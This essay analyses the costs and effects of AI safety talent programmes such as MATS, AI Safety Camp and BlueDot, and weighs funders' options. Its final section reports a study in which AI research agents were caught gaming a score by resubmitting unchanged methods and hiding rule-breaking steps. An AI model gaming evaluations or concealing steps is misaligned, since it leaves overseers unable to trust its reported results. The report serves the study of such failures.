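The figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe what programmes spend or hope to raise. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. This $27,000 excludes housing, meals, travel and staff. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which adds to the cost.

Suppose the invented fellowship from the previous section also spent $27,000 on each of its 100 participants. It would cost $135,000 for each of the 20 people it moved into the field, or $675,000 for each of the four left after subtracting 80% for displacement. These figures aren't estimates for MATS, because nobody has published an estimate of its counterfactual effect. Some of MATS's spending also pays for research that fellows do during the programme, so not all of it is a cost of training.

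In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, but said they had done no research. Later budgets make the guess look reasonable. For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp thought it could run 25 projects with $40,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier years. With five people per project, as in the ninth edition, that is about $490 per person, or 1/55 of what a MATS fellow receives in stipend and computing alone. But the camp is part-time and online, and the commenter also thought it had less impact than MATS.

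For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked for up to $126,000 to cover basic running costs, without saying how many projects that would support. BlueDot Impact says it has raised $71 million and that over 10,000 people have taken its courses. That is about $7,000 raised per person, but a course place doesn't cost that much to provide, because BlueDot also makes grants and runs in-person programmes, and it may not have spent all the money yet.

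None of these figures replaces the 2023 estimates, because none accounts for what participants would have done otherwise. They are still useful for updating the costs in a comparison. A funder considering MATS or the camp today should use current budgets and make its own estimate of how many people each adds.

### What the next dollar buys

All the results so far are averages, a programme's total benefit divided by its total spending. A funder deciding whether to expand a programme needs the marginal cost, the extra spending required for each extra unit of benefit, which can differ greatly from what the average implies.

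In CAIS's model, for example, a version of the NeurIPS workshop with $75,000 less in prize money would cost $35,000 and still produce 250 of the original 360 QARYs. The extra $75,000 therefore buys only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. That is less than half the full workshop's average of 3,300 and about a fifth of the cheaper version's. The social would be even harder to expand. A second one at the same conference would probably attract many of the same people, so spending $1 million on socials would not produce the 29,000 QARYs implied by the social's average.

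The camp's budget for its eleventh edition shows the same pattern. The first 25 projects would cost about $2,400 each. Another $30,000 would pay for a third organiser and ten more projects, at $3,000 each. A further $230,000 would mostly pay for stipends and add only five projects, at $46,000 each. The stipends might still be worthwhile if they keep good people from dropping out or let people in poorer countries take part, but a donor who mainly wants more projects should stop at $70,000.

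Marginal cost can also be lower than average cost. Atlas had $1.36 million in fixed costs, so an extra student cost about $68,000 rather than the average of $80,000, assuming the organisers could find one who was equally promising.

The benefit of each additional participant can also change. When money was short in summer 2023, MATS tried to give each scholarship to the mentor with whom it would do the most good. MATS thought it might be worth giving an experienced mentor four scholars before giving a less experienced one any. But a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. If the next stage of the pipeline is full, even an extra graduate who costs very little to train can add no benefit.

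### A few exceptional graduates

Cost per researcher gives every researcher equal weight. A critic of AI Safety Camp's appeal objected that a few people produce most of the impact, and that Arb should have measured the total value of alumni's research instead of counting alumni.

Suppose a programme costs $2 million and has 100 graduates, of whom 95 produce 1 QARY each and five produce 100 each. Those five account for 84% of the 595 QARYs produced. A second programme costs $1 million and also has 100 graduates, but each produces only 1 QARY. The second programme costs half as much per graduate, but the first is about three times as cost-effective, producing about 298 QARYs per $1 million compared with 100.

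This makes small programmes very hard to evaluate. If one graduate in 20 is exceptional, a class of 30 has about a 21% chance of containing none. A class with none would produce 30 QARYs, while a class with three would produce 327. The same programme could appear more than ten times better one year than another by luck alone.

A reader of MATS's summer 2023 report suspected that one to five of its 60 scholars would account for most of the programme's impact. MATS replied that this was plausible and that it wanted to investigate, but would have to wait 3 to 12 months after the programme to assess scholars' research and careers. The QARY model can include exceptional people by raising a programme's average ability, but the modellers kept the student programmes' averages close to 1. They thought researchers' ability might appear to vary by several orders of magnitude once they had published,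 but that programmes could predict these differences much less well in advance.

How much this favours selective programmes depends on how well they can predict who is talented. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers argued that a funder should back only programmes like MATS if only the most talented people matter and MATS never rejects any of them. The organiser doubted the first condition and thought the second absurd. If selection is unreliable, an inexpensive programme that admits many people may find some whom MATS would miss. Several camp participants have gone on to MATS.

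Thomas-Walters's point that outstanding people may succeed without help applies to the camp's alumni too. But one donor, who works at Apollo Research, said there was a good chance they would never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp, and thought four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended it. The organiser was less certain how many of the camp's most successful alumni had needed it, and had asked Arb to interview them about this. When a handful of people account for most of the value, an evaluator with limited time should probably interview them first, check their answers with former mentors, and look at what they were doing before they applied.

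## Deciding where the effort should go

Funders have to choose before anyone is sure what limits the field. They can list the competing explanations for slow growth, give each a probability, and estimate how many people each option would add if each explanation were true. They can then pick the option with the highest average, weighted by those probabilities, and write down before spending anything what observation would change their choice.

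### Training or mentors: an invented choice

Suppose a funder has $1 million and believes the field has either too few suitable applicants or too few people to supervise them. The money could pay for training or for developing mentors.

| Use of $1 million | If applicants are scarce | If supervision is scarce | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 people | 2 people | 11 people |
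| Developing mentors | 5 people | 15 people | 10 people |
| Half on each | 12.5 people | 8.5 people | 10.5 people |

If p is the probability that applicants are scarce, training adds 2 + 18p people on average and developing mentors adds 15 − 10p. The two are equal when p is 13/28, so training adds more people on average if the funder puts the chance that applicants are scarce above about 46%.

A funder who puts the probability at 50% should pay for training, and one who puts it at 40% should pay for mentors. Interviews with a few dozen employers can't show which estimate is right, but small errors near the threshold make little difference on average. A funder who is confident and wrong loses far more, and could add 2 people instead of 15. At 50%, splitting the money adds an average of only half a person fewer than spending it all on training, and it always adds at least 8.5 people.

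At even odds, a funder who learned the answer first would add 20 people half the time and 15 the other half, for an average of 17.5. That is 6.5 more than the average of 11 without knowing the answer. If the money for finding out came from the same $1 million, the funder could spend up to about $370,000 on it, because the remaining $630,000 would still add an average of 11 people.

Real evidence is less certain. Suppose the funder looks for teams that reject good applicants and then hire soon after gaining a manager. The funder expects a 70% chance of finding this pattern if supervision is scarce and a 20% chance if applicants are scarce. Finding it would lower the probability that applicants are scarce from 50% to 22%, and the money should go to mentors. Otherwise, the probability would rise to 73%, and the money should go to training. This check is worth about three people. If the two chances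 were 50% and 45%, neither result would change the decision, so the check would be worthless.

Choosing the sign in advance is important because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. If a programme's graduates can't find jobs, its staff could say that employers are too cautious, or that the programme needs more money to attract better applicants.

The calculation can't reveal that an explanation is missing from the list. If the real problem is that employers fail to recognise good candidates, both options might add almost nobody. The yields are also guesses, particularly since they should exclude people who just displace someone else. A funder should try several plausible sets of numbers and see whether the choice stays the same.

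### What organisations did with their analyses

MATS's decisions after its 2024 interviews resemble the split in the example. It favoured Iterators, partly because it thought experienced ones could often do a Connector's job. But yams and colleagues wanted to avoid selecting strongly against Amplifiers, who were in short supply. They recommended treating MATS as a residency for Connectors and putting less weight on those participants' short-term results.

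About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. He meant people who work between operations and research, like technical programme managers in software companies, and who understand the research well enough to manage the people doing it. He did not mean operations staff in general, since MATS had plenty of applicants for its operations jobs and was hiring only 2–3% of them. Relatively few MATS alumni had taken Amplifier jobs, so producing many Amplifiers evidently took more than not screening them out. Kidd said the field still had no good way to train people for these jobs.

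MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders. Its page on people from the funder Coefficient Giving lists a chief of staff and an operations associate under that track.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the 2024 decision got more people into useful work. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had studied its results for years but still found it hard to tell what would have happened otherwise. In an online argument, a critic claimed that half of recent fellows could not really say why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd thought this was wrong, but he agreed that the proportion of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seemed to have fallen. He thought their number had generally risen as the programme grew.

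MATS could settle part of this dispute with documents it already has. Fellows write a research plan partway through the programme, explaining which danger their work addresses and how it would help. Outside researchers could score plans from several years without knowing which year each came from.

#### Coefficient Giving's priorities

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has put more money into growing the field and become more active in deciding what to create. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), a member of its capacity-building team writes that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and employs a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. She considers university groups and workshops for young people extremely neglected relative to their past impact. According to Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant*,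 the team's funding call covers projects that support people already in the field, contribute to public discussion, or bring in newcomers, including people from outside computer science.

Some of the evidence for this comes from Open Philanthropy's surveys of career influences. In 2023, respondents listed their four most important influences without prompting, and 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%. This suggests that deliberate efforts affect careers, but answers about past careers can't show which stage of the pipeline is short of people now.

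By May, Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* described a different constraint, a shortage of staff to investigate grants. The organisation expected to give around $1 billion to AI work in 2026. It had begun to identify gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, which takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and had closed one of its funding calls to make time for this. It reported strong success so far but gave no results that outsiders could check.

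A commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled, because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and the fund's temporary staff had directed millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that such organisations might be seeking other donors, fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for additional funding, or be waiting for someone to assess them.

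If this is right, another $1 million given to Coefficient Giving might go unspent until its grantmakers have time to assess more organisations. A donor who can assess organisations independently could do more by finding a good one that is still waiting and funding it directly. Coefficient Giving was advertising jobs in the same post, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage of grantmakers. But it also extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, which is some evidence that the shortage was real.

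### Six ways to spend the next million

Employers with long lists of unfinished experiments favour training more junior researchers, while MATS's later interviews support developing more mentors. Kidd still called mentorship the main bottleneck when he spoke to Haimes, although 275 people had applied to mentor in the summer programme and he thought at least 100 good ones had not got places. These unplaced applicants could supervise fellows elsewhere, and he had been passing their names to other programmes. Funding places for them to mentor would be quicker than developing new mentors, but it would not help employers who need permanent supervisors.

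*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews documents collected in April 2026, likewise concludes that the field probably needs more leaders. It also warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

Kairos and Constellation, which announced their residency in the post by Topaz and colleagues, favour generalists. They planned for 15 to 30 residents and hoped to place most of those looking for work in full-time roles within 12 months. The residency was due to finish on 28 August 2026, so they should be able to report by late summer 2027 whether they met this goal. It would be useful if they also reported who else the employers had considered. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* gives their view some support, since chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find. But so were Mandarin speakers, people with policy experience,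 and European citizens who know about AI, and a general course would not supply most of these.

The case for recruiting experienced career changers is that they already have professional judgement and outside contacts, which participants in *AI safety is maturing*, the smaller interview study on generalists, thought took years to develop. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* also argues for better routes into the field for people in mid-career. But these recruits may be leaving valuable work. One reader of Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another knew two doctors from public health who now did exceptional work on AI risk. Neither comment settles whether such moves are worthwhile, but when a funder estimates the value of a recruit, it should subtract the good that person would otherwise have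 done.

Better matching is probably the cheapest option to test. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references were of little use because every professor calls their students brilliant. They wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of research judgement, speed, communication and independence. A few programmes could use the same form for a year, then ask whether employers had interviewed anyone because of it. The forms will be no more useful than the references if mentors praise everyone in them.

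| Option | Adds most when | Sign that the money should move |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | Employers have supervisors and funded posts but few good applicants | Many of last year's graduates are still looking for work |
| Mentors | Teams reject good applicants because nobody can supervise them | Teams gain supervisors and still don't hire |
| Generalists | Non-research posts stay empty after wide advertising | Recruits from other fields do equally well without special training |
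| Career changers | Experienced outsiders learn the field quickly | Their managers still have to make most decisions for them after six months |
| New organisations | People and donors want to support work that no employer offers | New groups mostly take staff from existing ones |
| Better matching | Good applicants and funded posts exist at the same time | Employers see better evidence about candidates and make the same choices |

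#### The case for founders

The remaining option is to help people start organisations. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reported that applications to mentor at MATS were increasing by 50% a year, while the number of researchers in the field was increasing by 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd discussed making it 10 to 100 times as large, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year over the same period.

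Kidd thought the main constraint was a shortage of founders and training programmes. He argued that people who might have founded organisations become researchers instead because researchers get more status, more pay, and better access to offices and advisers. He said some funders had also deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He wanted more incubators, funding calls aimed at new organisations, and careers advice that treated founding as a normal path. He declared a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself, and admitted that many of his claims had less support than he would have liked.

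Kidd answered three objections. To people who think the field lacks good ideas, he listed research agendas that could absorb more staff and suggested prizes for new agendas. He thought high standards at later stages could keep rapid growth from lowering quality. To the objection that great founders may succeed without help, he replied that the start-up programme Y Combinator has still produced good companies, and he doubted he could have expanded MATS without the contacts he made at one workshop.

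A critic replied that if people are filtered out later, some of them will feel that the field owes them something and will try to weaken its standards or look better than they are. Selectors would then find every sign of ability harder to trust. Kidd had felt little pressure of this kind at MATS.

The critic also pointed out that AI safety lacks the market forces that correct ordinary founders, because a charity doing useless research can continue for as long as it pleases its donors. Founders therefore need to understand the problem well. The critic feared that young founders without this understanding would sell training environments to the companies building more powerful AI. Kidd knew of two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. The critic expected many more such start-ups within two years.

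The point about market forces is persuasive, but it supports being selective about founders more than having fewer of them. Selectivity also increases the loss to existing teams, because the people with the best understanding may already be supervising others. In the earlier model, a team loses four supervision places each time a senior leaves to start something. Bergal avoids some of this problem by looking at the people research organisations would hire next. She thinks many of them could found or be early staff at an organisation that develops talent, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the organisations she names, told her he did not know how many had the ability.

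### Could these programmes speed up dangerous AI?

People who learn to do AI safety research can also use their skills to make AI more capable. If they do, the programme that trained them could bring forward the danger it was meant to prevent.

A commenter on Bergal's post answered this with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS then sends 500 people into each, the ratio falls to 10,500 to 1,500, or 7 to 1, even though half of the graduates went into capabilities. The commenter considered that share very pessimistic, and MATS's 2024 alumni survey implied a much lower one, with about three people in capabilities for every 100 employed in safety.

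This test is too easy to pass. A programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would still improve the ratio slightly, to 9.9 to 1. Any programme that sends more than one in 11 of its graduates into safety improves the ratio. The argument also holds only if the ratio is what matters. If 500 more capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward by a year, everyone working on safety has a year less, whatever the ratio.

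Comparing the good and the harm directly works better. In 2023, MATS estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety would offset the harm from 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, reasoning that safety had more easy work left and that most capabilities researchers did nothing important. In the discussion of Bergal's post, Kidd put the break-even point closer to 100 capabilities researchers per safety researcher, though he thought 10 was also reasonable. He said that eight MATS alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities. That ratio is much less favourable than the survey's figure but still far better than either break-even point.

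Correcting for what graduates would have done anyway could make the ratio worse. Suppose 80 graduates work in safety and 10 in capabilities. At the rates from the invented fellowship, the programme moved only about 23 of the 80 into safety, and after 80% displacement the field gained fewer than five people. If the programme also caused all 10 capabilities careers, and those 10 displaced nobody, it added more than twice as many people to capabilities as to safety. It would still do more good than harm if each added safety researcher did more than about 2.2 times as much good as each added capabilities researcher did harm.

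That case is deliberately harsh. MATS thought most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since only 10% were undergraduates and the typical scholar was a graduate student in a technical subject. Capabilities jobs also attract many applicants, so a scholar who takes one probably displaces someone else. For ordinary graduates, the conclusion therefore holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about how many people the programme added. It depends more on whether the safety work is useful. One commenter worried that methods for controlling today's models might mainly help companies build stronger models that those methods can't control.

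Averages are less reassuring about the few people who start companies. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founded, loosely speaking, as a result of efforts to build a community concerned about AI risk. If so, field-building may already have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for those companies must also credit it for the wider movement working on catastrophic risk. She thought that without the companies or the movement, the world would have faced the same dangers with less preparation. She also expected field-building to accelerate AI much less in the future, if at all, because AI now attracts enormous resources from people with no connection to AI safety.

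Her second point is more useful to a funder, who can't undo those foundings. Programmes still differ in how safe they are. Oliver Habryka thought some field-building was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test was whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. Funders could apply a similar test by recording each graduate's work as well as their employer, and by looking separately at anyone who founds a company.

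### Will the training pay off in time?

Another objection is that AI may take over safety research before new researchers become good at it. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. That reader would already give less priority to the earlier stages of the pipeline.

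Bergal agreed that short timelines count somewhat against programmes for secondary-school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, begin useful work less than a year after getting involved. These are her impressions, but they are consistent with Hana's 33 weeks of training.

The delay before people start work can matter more than the bottleneck. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that automation makes the work useless. Someone who starts four years later can then expect to do only 24% as much useful work (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If developing mentors takes four years longer than training juniors, the 5 or 15 people it adds are worth only 1.2 or 3.6 people added by training. Training is then the better choice if the chance that applicants are scarce is above about 8%, down from 46%. A funder who believes in both short timelines and a shortage of supervisors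 should therefore look for experienced people who could supervise within months.

#### What automated researchers can already do

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides direct evidence on automation. It tested AI agents on ten problems, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, running the experiments and learning from one another's scores.

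For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents' methods also improved results on a test they had never seen and on larger models.

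Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher working for eight hours, although this leaves out the cost of the computers used for training.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the contest was uneven. Only the agents could test and revise their ideas, and the scoring made revision especially valuable. A method got zero overall unless it improved the result on every test, and an agent could see which test had failed and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

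Even so, this is bad news for programmes that mainly teach people to run standard experiments on problems with good tests. A human allowed to revise might have beaten the agents, but would have to be much better to justify the difference in cost. Many fellowships train Iterators for roughly this kind of work.

One possible reply is that most of the value lies outside research. Habryka argued that people in AI safety do most good by helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the risk. Kairos and Constellation train generalists partly because they think AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work. This may be right, but anyone who makes this reply accepts the objection as it applies to researchers.

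A better defence of training researchers is that people in the experiment still chose the problems, checked that the tests measured them, and set rules against cheating. Without a reliable test, nobody would have known which of the agents' methods worked. The rules were needed too, because monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

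Much of the most important safety research has no such test. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary experiments but find conceptual work much harder to judge. Agents that are cheap to run could therefore make people who can design good tests and spot bad arguments more valuable, because each of them could direct far more research. Automated experiments might eventually help with the conceptual work too, which would shorten the time those people are needed.

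This is a good reason to keep training researchers, but probably fewer of them and for different work. A fellowship could spend less time on running known experiments and more on designing tests and finding mistakes in agents' results. It should also prefer people who already have some research judgement, which takes longest to develop.

A funder could decide now what result would end its support for the older kind of training. It could repeat the experiment with three groups: agents alone, agents working with recent fellowship graduates, and agents working with experienced researchers. All three groups could revise their methods. If the agents working with graduates did no better than the agents alone on tests none of them had seen, the funder should stop paying to train people for that work.
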